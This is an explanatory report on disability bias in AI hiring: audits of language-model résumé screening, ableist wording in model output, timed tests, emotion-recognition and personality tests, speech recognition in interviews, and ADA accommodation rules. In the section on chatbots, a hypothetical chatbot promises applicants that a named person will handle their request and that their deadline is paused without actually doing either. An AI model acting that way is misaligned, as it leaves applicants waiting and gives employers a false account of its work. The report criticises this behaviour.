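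Even so, the experiment suggests that employers need to keep the whole disability field out of the model's input. An applicant cannot reliably protect herself by declining to answer, because a model may treat that answer as a signal too. Deleting only the "yes" answers would not be enough either, since a blank among hundreds of "no" answers is easy to interpret. If the screening system stores form answers and résumés in the same record, the employer has to make sure the disability answer is not sent to the model with the rest. Requests for accommodation, and recruiters' notes about them, also need to be kept out.

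### A larger audit on newer models

No known study exactly replicates the GPT-4 experiment on current models. The closest is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), a much larger study of 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, across 177 occupations. The researchers generated 100 candidates per occupation and wrote eight versions of each résumé, covering every combination of two genders, two races and whether a disability was reported. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

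The paired candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the disability label separately from that of each qualification. Across the 20 models trained to follow instructions, the kind employers would use, the label lowered the log odds of selection by 0.066, or the odds by about 6 percent. In a choice between two otherwise equal candidates, the disabled one would be chosen about 48 times out of 100. Half a year less education had a similar effect.

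That figure is an average across models. Some favoured disabled candidates, while others penalised them by more than 6 percent, so an employer can't assume that the average applies to the model it uses.

Wang and colleagues compared the 6 percent figure with a meta-analysis of field experiments in which employers gave disabled applicants 41 percent fewer positive responses. The comparison is encouraging but rough, because the 41 percent comes from real employers deciding whether to reply to an application, while the 6 percent comes from models forced to choose between two invented people.

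Developers first train a model on large amounts of ordinary text, then on selected examples so that it follows instructions and human preferences. The second stage increased the disability penalty from 0.035 to 0.087 in log odds across the ten models available both before and after it. It also increased the models' preference for female and Black candidates.

The researchers suggest that the training examples are partly responsible. In the safety examples used for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, conversations advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34 percent less common than those advocating it for gender and 40 percent less common than those for race. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the examples and retraining the model.

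The disability label reduced the odds of selection by about 7 percent for candidates with some work experience and by about 11 percent for those with none. A disabled person who has never had a job therefore loses points for the empty work history and also loses more for the disability than an experienced applicant would.

The study's main weakness is that it represented disability as a single yes-or-no statement near the top of the résumé. It therefore could not test whether mentioning depression hurts a candidate more than mentioning deafness, as the GPT-4 counts suggested.

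This audit and the disclosure experiment both added a mention of a disability to otherwise unchanged applications. *PopResume* (2026), a study of fairness testing, argues that inserting a trait by hand breaks its natural links with the rest of a résumé. Disability often comes with employment gaps or a shorter work history. Matched résumés isolate a model's reaction to the word "disability", but they leave out any disadvantage caused by a gap, so the total disadvantage could be considerably larger than 6 percent.

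### What models write about disabled candidates

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied the language that models use. They asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many profiles also specified a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. Five repeats of each combination of 47 profiles, two jobs and six models produced 2,820 conversations.

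The researchers checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm. Five concern disability specifically:

- assuming that everyone with a condition is alike
- treating the candidate as less capable or independent
- presenting technology as a fix for the disability
- raising or accommodating the expected prejudice of others, such as parents or clients
- offering help that the candidate has not asked for

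The other three, which can affect any marginalised group, are calling someone inspiring because of their identity, crediting them with extraordinary abilities because of it, and valuing them mainly for diversity. The researchers used a version of GPT-5 to label most of the conversations after checking its labels against those of human experts.

At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7 percent of the conversations about disabled candidates. The models made the most remarks about technology when discussing blind candidates, and they often credited autistic candidates with unusual focus or attention to detail. Four widely used tools for detecting toxic language flagged none of this.

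The 99.7 percent figure probably overstates the problem. At least one of the harms appeared in 43.3 percent (26 out of 60) of the conversations for the comparison profile, which mentioned no disability or other identity. This suggests that some of the categories pick up ordinary hiring talk. The study's examples of harmful framing also include a conversation about whether a blind developer could write code with a screen reader, which an employer might need to discuss when working out a reasonable accommodation.

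A model can use biased wording, such as patronising praise, about a candidate and still recommend her. The evidence on wording and selection also differs for candidates who belong to more than one marginalised group. In the conversations, adding a marginalised gender or caste to a disability increased the three general harms by 10 to 51 percent, compared with 6 percent for a dominant gender or caste. In the choices Wang and colleagues recorded, the disability penalty did not differ significantly for women or for Black candidates.

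In its explanations, GPT-4 used the word "commendable" 30 times about the CVs that mentioned a disability, usually just before a criticism, and never about the version that didn't mention one. A model-written summary that calls someone's work commendable but not quite relevant could discourage a recruiter from hiring them, even if the score beside it is fair.

### How results change between model releases

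Audit results for one model may not apply to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the race and gender audit from June 2026, found that GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with distinctively Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, two of them only weakly. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable gap.

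Racial gaps also varied with model size. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap in the audit, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no measurable gap. Gender preferences varied by model as well. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while later models favoured women or showed no preference.

Wang and colleagues used a different method and also found that recent models tend to favour Black and female candidates, which makes this reversal more credible. They found no such reversal for disability, so a vendor that shows its model treats race and gender evenly has shown very little about how the model treats disability.

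Differences this small only show up in large audits. The June audit made 24,024 comparisons per model, using four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings. Even for GPT-3.5-turbo, the two applicants in a pair received different decisions only 5.8 percent of the time. In a test with 60 pairs, like the GPT-4 experiment, a gap of 2.12 points would amount to about one application.

A disability audit on this scale would be harder to design because auditors can signal race by changing only the name on a résumé, but they have no equally simple way to signal disability. A form answer, a sentence in a cover letter and an award each give the model different information, so an audit should test all three. Each disability-related award also needs a neutral control, such as an equally prestigious athletics award. The audit should cover several conditions separately, because the GPT-4 results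 differed so much by condition.

Suppose it tested six conditions, each signalled in those three ways, plus one version of the application with no disability. Those 19 versions would require 19 × 24,024 = 456,456 decisions per model, before adding any neutral controls. This is feasible, since Wang and colleagues collected about two million choices in total.

Repeated runs would add to the cost. The June audit scored each application once with each model, at a setting intended to make the model's answers repeatable. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which tested how four current open models respond when a résumé gains or loses a qualification, used the same setting but ran every résumé 20 times, because a model's answers can still vary between calls. The whole audit would also have to be repeated for each new model an employer adopts.

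None of the disability studies described here tested a commercial screening product, and even a very large audit of language models would not establish how those products behave. A product that extracts only skills from a résumé may never process the name of a scholarship, while another may pass the entire document to a model with the vendor's own instructions. The GPT-4 experiment more closely resembles a recruiter pasting CVs into a chatbot, because the researchers adapted their prompts from online recruiting advice.

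Real applications would be better evidence, but the data usually omit disability. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with records of who had succeeded. Its demographic data covered gender and race but not disability.

### Instructions, redaction and withheld answers

Written instructions are the easiest remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. They reduced GPT-4's bias much more for some disabilities than for others, and nobody has shown that the same text would work on a current model. A University of Washington (2024) article about the experiment warned that recruiters may not realise that bias can persist despite instructions. An employer that relies on instructions should test each condition separately. It should also include some pairs in which the disabled candidate is clearly less qualified,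 to check that the instructions have not created a preference for disabled candidates.

Removing disability cues from a résumé may not hide the disability, because models can often infer the missing information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,100 résumés for the Singapore job market without names or other direct identifiers. Models could still infer ethnicity and gender from languages, hobbies and volunteering, and they favoured candidates whose details suggested Chinese or Caucasian men. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be inferred from AI-written German résumés after anonymisation. Neither study tested disability, but a résumé could reveal it in similar ways, such as through volunteering at a support group or a long employment gap.

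Redaction can also take away credit that an applicant has earned. The shorter CV in the GPT-4 experiment omits every disability-related item, including a leadership award and a scholarship. Plain GPT-4 ranked it above the longer CV in 45 of 60 comparisons, so an applicant would usually have ranked higher by leaving these achievements out. Yet when the same items had no disability or other theme, the longer CV ranked higher every time.

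Redaction software might work better if it deleted only the reference to disability and kept the award. Applicants who rename an award risk being accused of falsifying their résumé, but an employer's software could mask the word for every applicant. The disability studies did not test this. Masking might work well for a general leadership award, but less well for an organisation whose name makes little sense without the masked word.

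Withholding disclosure data has the strongest case of the three. It removes the signal that Kamruzzaman and Kim tested, and most of what Wang and colleagues tested, since they put the disability statement in a similar standard block. It also doesn't reduce accuracy, because a ticked box is not evidence of whether someone can do the job. It does not help applicants who mention a disability in their résumé or cover letter, so employers that use language models to rate whole documents still need to test how those mentions affect the ratings.

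The employer can still use the form answers to check its screening for bias. In the study that used the 10,000 real pairs, researchers kept gender and race out of the scoring and used them only for this kind of check. An employer could likewise compare pass rates by disability answer after screening, while keeping individual answers from both the model and the recruiters. The comparison would be incomplete because many disabled applicants decline to answer, but it could still reveal a large gap that the employer would otherwise miss.

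## Tests, games and video interviews that measure the impairment instead of the skill

Applicants who get past the résumé stage often have to take a test, play a game or record an interview. These assessments could correct a résumé filter's mistakes. A former nurse, for example, can show on a programming test that she has skills her job titles don't reflect. But every format also requires abilities unrelated to the skill being tested, such as good eyesight, fast hands or clear speech. When an applicant scores low, the software usually can't distinguish a lack of skill from difficulty with the format.

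### What goes into a score

A test score reflects the skill an employer wants to measure plus everything else a person needs to take the test. In the EEOC's example of a memory game, players also need eyesight. Nearly all of them can see the screen, so eyesight barely affects their ranking, and a validation study would probably find the game valid even though eyesight determines a blind applicant's whole score.

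Title I, at 42 U.S.C. 12112(b)(7), requires employers to choose and administer tests so that, when an applicant has impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, the results reflect what the test is supposed to measure rather than the impairment. It exempts tests that are meant to measure those skills. In an example from the Department of Justice, a school district passes over an applicant with a vision impairment for a staff assistant job because of a low score on a computer test that requires sight. If the applicant can do the job, the district must use an accessible test of the relevant skills or adjust the hiring process in some other way.

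According to the EEOC's appendix to its regulations, the rule requires employers to provide an accessible test to people who ask for one in advance, but not to offer everyone a choice of formats. The rule covers only sensory, manual and speaking impairments, so an applicant with depression would normally have to rely on the screen-out rule or the general duty to accommodate.

An accessible version doesn't help when the impairment affects the skill itself. If a brain injury has weakened an applicant's memory, her low score on the memory game is accurate, and the screen-out test determines whether the employer may reject her for it.

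### A timed test

A hypothetical 60-minute test has 60 questions and a pass mark of 70 percent, or 42 correct answers. Most applicants need about a minute per question. One applicant has limited use of her hands and needs about a minute and a half because entering her answers takes longer. She gets 90 percent of the questions she attempts right, but she only has time for 40, so she finishes with 36 correct answers and fails.

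When an applicant runs out of time, her score is her accuracy times the time allowed, divided by the time she needs. Here that is 0.9 × 60 ÷ 90, or 60 percent. Even with perfect knowledge she would have failed, because she had time to answer only 40 of the 60 questions, or 67 percent.

| Invented applicant | Minutes allowed | Questions attempted | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, needs 1.5 times as long | 60 | 40 | 36 | 60% |
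| Same applicant with extra time | 90 | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 75% accurate, ordinary speed | 60 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 90% accurate, needs twice as long | 90 | 45 | 40 or 41 | about 68% |

Under the standard limit, the employer would reject her and pass someone who knows the material less well. Ninety minutes would be enough for her, but not for an applicant who needs twice the standard time. Some vendors offer only one extension. Criteria's *Making Time Adjustments to Accommodate Accessibility Needs* tells employers that they can multiply the time for many of its tests by 1.5, with no larger option.

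Extra time distorts the result when speed is the skill being tested. A live captioner has to keep up with people talking, so a test that gave her 90 minutes to caption an hour of speech would not show whether she could do the job. Criteria excludes its typing test from the time adjustment, presumably for this reason. Even so, the employer should let applicants use the equipment they would have at work, because someone who types slowly may caption quickly with dictation software.

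Extra time can also overcorrect. If most applicants run out of time, an extra half hour would help almost anyone, and a person who needed only ten more minutes would gain an unfair advantage. When speed doesn't matter for the job, the employer can avoid this by giving everyone 90 minutes, which also means many disabled applicants never have to ask for extra time. Criteria's settings allow this for a whole vacancy.

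### Games and personality questionnaires

A reaction game measures the time it takes to see a signal, decide what to do and press a key. A tremor slows only the last step. If the vendor reports the total as "processing speed", it mistakes a slower key press for slower thinking.

In gridChallenge, a memory game from the consulting firm Aon, the player memorises the positions and order of highlighted shapes, answers an unrelated question, such as whether a pattern is symmetrical, and then tries to recall the shapes. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), filed with the Federal Trade Commission, alleges that the game has a high risk of discriminating against disabled people. It cites several meta-analyses that found that autistic people score lower on average on working-memory tests, and other research with similar findings for some mental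 health conditions. Those studies used other tests, so they are only indirect evidence about gridChallenge. But if gridChallenge scores show the same gap, making the game more accessible would not remove it, and an employer would have to show that the job needs this kind of memory.

Some vendors adjust scores instead of changing the task. Arctic Shores' *How does the reasonable adjustment work?* tells candidates that, depending on their disability, the company changes their scores, gives them extra time on aptitude tests, or does both. It also says the company has validated these adjustments with data from candidates and research participants. Adjusting scores is quick and probably helps on average, but two people with dyslexia may lose very different numbers of points on the same game, so a standard correction can be too large for one and too small for the other.

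Personality questionnaires make few physical demands, and here the dispute is mostly about content. Aon's ADEPT-15 shows applicants two statements at a time and asks which one they agree with more, and how strongly. They can't skip a pair or reject both statements. The software uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, then estimates up to 15 traits, with names such as "Awareness", "Liveliness" and "Positivity". (The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* also objects to personality tests.)

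The ACLU alleges that several of these traits are close proxies for autism, depression and anxiety. Its client, an autistic applicant, recalled the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." The Autism Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire clinicians use to screen for autism, contains nearly the same statement in reverse. Only a few ADEPT-15 statements are public, and some of the ACLU's examples come from the client's memory, so it is hard to judge how much of the questionnaire overlaps with clinical ones.

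The complaint's evidence on reliability is stronger because it comes from Aon's own technical documentation. When people took ADEPT-15 twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was below 0.7 for 10 of the 15 traits. On its blog, Aon had advised employers not to buy tests below that level. The lowest correlation was 0.44, for Awareness, the trait that the ACLU links most closely to autism. With a reliability of 0.44, a person whose true level is average would score below about the 23rd percentile or above about the 77th a third of the time. An employer that rejects people for low Awareness scores is therefore rejecting some of them by chance.

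Aon claimed in its marketing that it had developed ADEPT-15 to have minimal differences by disability status, among other characteristics. According to the ACLU, the only relevant step in the 166 pages of documentation was a review by outside lawyers, and the examples given were words such as "seeing" and "hearing". Aon also described a case in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. This result is reassuring about the group as a whole, but it could hide a low pass rate among autistic candidates.

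In a statement to the trade news site Legal Dive, Aon replied that its tools follow industry best practice and EEOC, legal and professional guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. Other screening only helps applicants who are still being considered after the test. In marketing material quoted by the ACLU, Aon presented the tests as a way to screen people out before the more expensive stages, and mentioned one company that had rejected 62 percent of its applicants this way.

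### Reading faces

Emotion recognition in hiring can mean that software reads emotions in the applicant's face, or that the applicant has to read them in other people's faces. The Department of Justice warned that a county government may screen out qualified people who are autistic or have speech impairments if it analyses applicants' faces and voices. The vendor Aon, however, said its video interview tool does not score visual cues, because the technology is not advanced enough.

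Emotify, the test at the centre of the ACLU's October 2026 complaint, requires applicants to judge emotions. According to Criteria's *Emotify*, the current help page for the test, one of its three parts shows 30 faces for three seconds each, and the applicant decides whether a word matches the emotion on the face. In the other two parts, applicants predict emotional reactions in everyday situations and choose the best way to manage an emotion.

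The faces task requires an applicant to see a photograph, read a word, interpret an expression and respond within three seconds. Criteria's time adjustment would presumably increase the limit to 4.5 seconds. That could help someone who reads slowly or has trouble with a mouse. It would probably do less for an autistic applicant who finds expressions hard to interpret, and it would do nothing for a blind applicant.

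Some hiring tests ask applicants to judge a person's emotions from an image, which a blind applicant can't do even with a screen reader. Luria and Aboulafia, who studied how disabled workers experience digital hiring tests, discussed one such task in Government Technology's *Digitized Discrimination*. The image had no written description for screen readers, and adding one would be difficult because "a woman frowning" gives away most of the answer. A blind employee would judge a colleague's mood from their voice and words, so a fair alternative might use recorded speech, but that would exclude many deaf applicants. Luria also argued that the image task does not accurately measure emotional intelligence or how people respond to emotionally complex situations at work.

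Criteria disagrees and calls Emotify appropriate for any role. Its product page says the test "accurately measures emotional intelligence" without the influence of self-report or other potential biases. *Emotify* (2020), Criteria's information brief for employers, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the scores of 322 people who took the test twice, about two weeks apart. That is respectable and much better than Aon's figure for Awareness. The brief also reports a correlation of 0.57 between combined scores on two of the test's three parts and scores on an established test of emotional understanding.

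The link to behaviour at work is much weaker. Among 931 people, the correlation between Emotify scores and self-reported conflict at work was −0.19, so the scores account for less than 4 percent of the differences in reported conflict (the square of the correlation). For self-reported trouble with stressful events, the correlation was −0.12, or about 1.4 percent. Criteria describes such correlations as strong and refers employers to case studies. Weak predictors can still be useful when an employer hires many people, but they are a poor reason to reject one applicant.

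None of the brief's figures are broken down by disability. A breakdown for autistic candidates would be the most useful evidence in the dispute, and Criteria is best placed to collect it from volunteers.

### Speech recognition and AI interviews

Most automated interview software first turns speech into text. The usual measure of accuracy for this step is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

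*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested eight commercial services, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make words hard to understand, and it is common in people with cerebral palsy. The leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2 percent for speakers with mild dysarthria, close to the benchmarks for typical speech, but every service had an error rate above 51 percent for severe dysarthria. With default settings, the large language models did no better than ordinary speech recognition on the severe cases, although they might be expected to work out unclear words from context.

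In a 150-word answer, an error rate of 2 percent means three mistakes, while 51 percent means about 77. The recordings came from a research collection, not from job interviews, and newer models may do better. We found no comparable figures from 2025 or 2026 for deaf speakers or people who stammer. Older studies found that speech recognition worked worse for several groups with speech disabilities, but the technology has changed too much since then to apply those figures to current products.

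An average error rate can hide these failures. If software gets 4 percent of words wrong for 998 applicants and 51 percent wrong for the other two, the overall rate is 4.1 percent. A vendor could report this figure honestly, and an employer would have no reason to suspect that two of the transcripts were unreadable.

A transcription error can affect an applicant's score in Aon's vidAssess-AI. According to the ACLU, citing research by one of the tool's developers, an IBM service transcribes the interview and a language model then labels parts of the transcript as positive or negative signs of ADEPT-15 traits. Suppose an applicant says "I calmed the customer" and the transcript reads "I called the customer". The sentence still makes sense, but a sign of composure has disappeared. A recruiter who reads only the transcript would not notice the error, whereas a garbled sentence might have prompted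 them to listen to the recording.

The scoring model can add mistakes even when the transcript is perfect. An applicant who finds speaking tiring may give short answers that contain fewer of the phrases that raise the model's score. The ACLU also alleges that vidAssess-AI shares the problems of ADEPT-15, since both tools score the same traits.

An AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions can compound an error. If it misinterprets the first answer, its next question may be about something the applicant never said, and her confused reply becomes part of the assessment. Someone who stammers may also pause for several seconds in the middle of a sentence, and software that treats silence as the end of an answer will interrupt. A longer overall time limit would not prevent this.

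HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews, lets candidates request extra time. It advises employers to have a person decide what other accommodations a candidate needs, because an automated solution is not always appropriate. If the software can't transcribe a candidate's speech, the obvious solutions are typed answers or a human interviewer. Deaf applicants may also need captions or an interpreter. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) announced a case alleging that HireVue's technology works worse for deaf applicants. Both companies deny the allegation, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*.

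Employers can also catch some errors without waiting for an accommodation request. Speech recognition software can often estimate how likely each word is to be correct. An employer could require the vendor to withhold the score when these estimates are low, and have a person listen to the recording. This won't catch mistakes that the software rates as likely to be correct, such as "called" for "calmed", so employers would still need to provide accommodations.

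Proctoring software, which watches for cheating during a test, can penalise disabled applicants without affecting their scores. It commonly flags people who look away from the screen, leave their seat or have another voice in the room. A person with low vision may lean out of the camera's view to read, and a screen reader may sound like someone supplying answers. The ACLU's complaint about Criteria also covers Criteria's AI proctoring and video interview tools, and alleges that such technology can perform worse for disabled applicants. An employer that automatically rejects flagged applicants is using the flag as a selection criterion, so the screen-out test should apply. A person who reviews the video and asks the applicant what happened could clear up many of these cases.

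### When a test becomes a medical question

A test given before a conditional job offer breaks the law if it asks disability-related questions or amounts to a medical examination, even if no one looks at the score. The EEOC counted an assessment as a medical examination if it sought information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health.

Many personality questions are not disability-related inquiries, even when the answers might have some connection with a disability such as depression. The EEOC's example is a test that asks whether an applicant's friends describe them as "generally optimistic". But if a person with major depressive disorder answers no and loses the job as a result, the test may still have screened them out unlawfully. An employer therefore can't defend a questionnaire just by showing that it contains no medical questions.

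*Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, decided in 2005 by the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, is the leading case on psychological tests. Rent-A-Center required employees seeking promotion to take a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it was interested only in personality traits and scored the answers by a vocational method, not a clinical one. The court still ruled that the test was a medical examination, because the inventory was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and using it hurt the job prospects of people with mental disabilities.

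The ruling means that an employer can't make a clinical test lawful by changing how it scores the answers. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a vendor's new test that resembles a clinical one, which is the main issue with Emotify. The ACLU alleges that Emotify closely mirrors diagnostic tests for autism and is likely to reveal information about a disability. It argues that this probably makes the test an unlawful inquiry or examination under both the ADA and California law. Criteria does not appear to have replied publicly, but it could argue that *Karraker* does not apply because it based the test on a theory of emotional intelligence and designed it for hiring.

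A hypothetical example shows why the ACLU may find it easier to prove screen-out than a medical inquiry. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are autistic, and 60 percent of them score low on a test of reading faces, compared with 20 percent of the other applicants. The low scorers would be 12 autistic people and 196 others. Fewer than 6 percent of the low scorers would be autistic, so an employer could not identify an autistic applicant from the score. But autistic applicants would score low three times as often as everyone else, which is strong evidence that the test tends to screen them out as a class.

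This doesn't defeat the inquiry argument, because clinical questionnaires also produce many false alarms and the court in *Karraker* did not ask how accurately the inventory identified illness. A court that focused on what a test is designed to find would probably side with Criteria, but one that focused on similar content and harmful effects might side with the ACLU.

The argument may be stronger against Aon. According to the ACLU, Aon took some of the statements it used to develop ADEPT-15 from the NEO Personality Inventory, which both employers and clinicians use. Direct statements about one's own difficulties also resemble medical questions more than a task with photographs does. When the ACLU filed its complaint in May 2024, its client's separate discrimination charges against Aon and an employer were pending at the EEOC. The complaints and charges remain allegations, not findings that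 a test broke the law.

Applicants may feel that a test exposes them, however a court would classify it. *The Impact of Digitized Hiring Assessments on Disabled Workers* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) reported that digital assessments may force people to reveal disabilities. Asking for an adjustment can have the same effect.

Criteria's *Guide to Accommodating Accessibility Requirements* describes an autistic candidate who explains that they have difficulty perceiving emotional cues. Testing this person's emotional intelligence "would not be appropriate", according to the guide, so the employer should leave out the test and could move the candidate to the next stage. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that Emotify suits any role. If an employer can judge this candidate without the test, it will have trouble arguing that the test is necessary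 for the job.

Candidates also have to disclose a disability to get the exemption, though Criteria offers to have its psychologists collect the details if they would rather not give them to the employer. An autistic applicant who first hears about Emotify when the invitation arrives must either disclose her disability before she has a job offer or take a test that the vendor itself considers unsuitable for people with her difficulty.

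## What happens when an applicant asks for an accommodation

An applicant who can't take a test or interview fairly in its standard form usually has to ask the employer to change it. Most of the rules for handling such a request are older than screening software and appear in the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002), which was still online in August 2026. The agency's 2022 guidance, since withdrawn, mainly applied the same rules to automated tools.

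### Telling applicants what to expect

An employer may describe its hiring process to applicants, including any timed test, and ask whether they will need an accommodation for it. But before a conditional offer, it generally may not ask whether they will need one for the job itself. The question "Do you need any accommodations?" on an application form could refer to either, unless the form mentions the hiring process.

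To show why employers should explain a tool in advance, the EEOC described an employer that rates productivity partly by keystrokes per minute. A blind employee who dictates instead of typing would get a poor rating, and would not know to ask for another measure unless the employer explained the method. The agency also suggested that employers name any disabilities that might lower the result.

Many invitations are too vague to be useful. Someone with a tremor can't tell from "You will complete a short online assessment" that the test is timed. A better invitation would state that the test has 60 questions, has a 60-minute limit and requires a mouse or keyboard. It would also give the name and address of a person to contact if a medical condition makes any of that difficult.

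### What counts as a request

According to the EEOC, applicants can request an accommodation in "plain English", without mentioning the ADA or using the phrase "reasonable accommodation". They can ask in conversation or in writing, and a relative, friend or health professional can ask on their behalf. They don't have to know the solution, as long as they describe the problem. The employer may then ask them to fill in a form, but it can't ignore the original request just because it wasn't made on the form.

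Software built around a form will miss some of these requests. A job coach might email from an address the system doesn't recognise. An applicant might explain at the start of a recorded interview that she stammers and needs longer to answer. Her remark would probably count as a request, but nobody will act on it unless someone watches the recording.

A request needs some link to a medical condition. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employee asks for a new chair because his is uncomfortable. This is not a request for accommodation, because he doesn't connect the chair to his health.

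Applicants often don't say that their request is related to a disability. The *Employers Practical Guide to Reasonable Accommodation During the Hiring Process*, from California State University, Long Beach, includes this sample request: "I need more time to complete the pre-interview online assessment". Under the EEOC's rule, that sentence alone may not count as a request for accommodation. But the applicant may have a disability and not want to mention it to a stranger, so the sensible response is to explain that accommodations are available and how to ask for one. The employer may give anyone that information without asking about their health.

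### A message to a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot invites an applicant to take a timed test, and she replies, "My hands are slow because of a condition, the timer is a problem." She has described a barrier and linked it to a medical condition, so her reply is a request for accommodation.

A chatbot designed mainly for technical support might tell her to close other browser tabs, check her connection and try a different mouse. The reply is polite and relevant to the words "slow" and "timer", but it addresses a computer fault rather than the difficulty with her hands. If the conversation ends there, the employer has received an accommodation request and not acted on it.

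Another bad reply would ask what condition she has, when it started and whether she takes medication for it. Once an applicant has requested an accommodation, an employer may ask for information it needs to assess the request, so a question about her condition is not always unlawful. But these answers would go far beyond what anyone needs to know to change a timer, and they would end up in a chat transcript that a recruiter might read.

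A good reply might read, "Thank you for telling us. We can look at changing the test, for example by giving you more time or letting you answer aloud. Maria Lopez handles these requests and will contact you by Thursday. Your test deadline is on hold until then. Please tell her what would work for you. You don't need to give medical details in this chat, and asking for a change will not count against you."

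The reply promises that a named person has the request and that the deadline is on hold. It doesn't promise a particular accommodation, which the chatbot probably has no authority to grant. A language model can easily write this message without creating a record for Maria Lopez or pausing the deadline. The applicant would then wait for a call while the system marked her test as overdue. The employer should therefore make the software send the message only after it has confirmed both steps.

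When a chatbot cannot determine whether a message is an accommodation request, it is usually better to forward the message to a person. If 30 applicants complain about the timer and only ten have a medical reason, someone has to read 20 extra messages, but a missed request could keep a qualified applicant from getting the job. Employers can measure how often a chatbot recognises requests by sending it test messages.

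### Who receives the request

Applicants often deal only with the vendor's website, so they tell the vendor about a problem. The EEOC warned that this can make the employer liable even if the vendor never passes the message on. It suggested either having the vendor forward every request promptly or requiring the vendor by contract to provide accommodations on the employer's behalf.

An employer that contracts with a vendor still has its own duty to provide accommodations. In an example from the EEOC's 2002 guidance, an employer hires a training company that refuses to supply braille materials for a blind employee. The employer must still provide them unless doing so would be an undue hardship. The example concerns employees, but an employer whose test vendor refuses an applicant's request would be in much the same position.

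According to HireVue's *ADA Compliance Steps*, an applicant can get extra time by opening the interview, clicking a link to request accommodations, choosing "Request Additional Time" and continuing. These steps don't involve a medical form or a wait for approval, so they are much easier than a normal request. But employers can turn the feature off and use their own procedure.

HireVue sends applicants to the hiring company for any accommodation other than extra time. A deaf applicant who needs captions and has only an automated invitation could have trouble reaching the company, because HireVue tells candidates that it can't provide a recruiter's contact details. An employer can solve this by putting a monitored address in the invitation.

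Other vendors also leave most decisions to employers. In *Accessibility, accommodations, and alternative interview methods*, Tolan tells candidates who use the video platform Spark Hire to contact the organisation that invited them, which decides whether to offer another format. The employer's settings partly determine whether candidates on interviewstream, another interview platform, can get captions, extra time or alternative formats. Candidates who need Criteria's time adjustment also have to get it from the employer.

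This division of work makes sense because only the employer knows what the job requires. But an employer can't assume that buying an accessible product takes care of accommodations. If a feature is off by default and nobody at the company knows about it, applicants don't benefit.

A delay can have the same effect as a refusal. The EEOC sets no deadline for a response, but it tells employers to act quickly. In one example, which the EEOC treats as a denial, an employee who uses a wheelchair asks twice for an accessible parking space, and after two months nobody has done anything. In hiring, a much shorter delay can do the same damage. If a test closes on Friday and the software draws up the shortlist on Monday, an applicant who asks for an accommodation on the Wednesday before the test closes gains nothing from an answer a week later unless the employer has held her place.

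### Medical evidence

If the disability or the need for an accommodation isn't obvious, the employer may ask for reasonable documentation. The EEOC limits this to evidence that the person has a disability covered by the ADA and needs an accommodation because of it. The employer can't normally demand complete medical records. If someone has two disabilities, the employer can ask only about the one that requires the accommodation. An applicant who refuses to provide reasonable documentation loses the right to the accommodation.

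An automated form can easily require too much documentation, since it has to cover every condition. It may require a doctor's letter from a blind applicant who has already provided one, or from someone whose need is obvious. It may also require an upload before anybody has read the request. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency that uses HireVue, handles this better. CISA's *HireVue Applicant Reasonable Accommodations Process* tells applicants to email a dedicated address and not to attach documents until the agency asks for them.

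Evidence also takes time to obtain. An applicant may wait three weeks for an appointment with a specialist, and the employer may fill the job before then. The EEOC allows employers to discuss limitations with the applicant instead of asking for documents, and employers may always do more than the law requires. For a small change such as an extra half hour, it will often be easier to take the applicant's word.

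### Choosing an alternative

The employer and the applicant are supposed to work out a solution together, in what the EEOC calls an informal, interactive process. The employer should give primary consideration to the applicant's preference, but may choose a cheaper or easier option if it is also effective.

Effectiveness is a fairly demanding standard. In an example from the EEOC, a lawyer with a severe vision disability asks for someone to read documents to her, but her employer gives her a magnifying device instead. She can read with it, but so slowly that she can't compete with her colleagues for promotion, so the device is not an effective accommodation.

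The same reasoning applies to a vendor's fixed menu of options. In the earlier example of a 60-question test, an applicant who needed twice the usual time still failed with 90 minutes. If the software offers only a 50 percent extension, the employer has to look for another accommodation, such as a longer session or spoken answers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which provides online tests for federal jobs, reviews each request case by case, according to its *Reasonable Accommodation for USA Hire Assessments*. Case-by-case review is slower than HireVue's button but can deal with needs the button doesn't cover, so an employer could use both.

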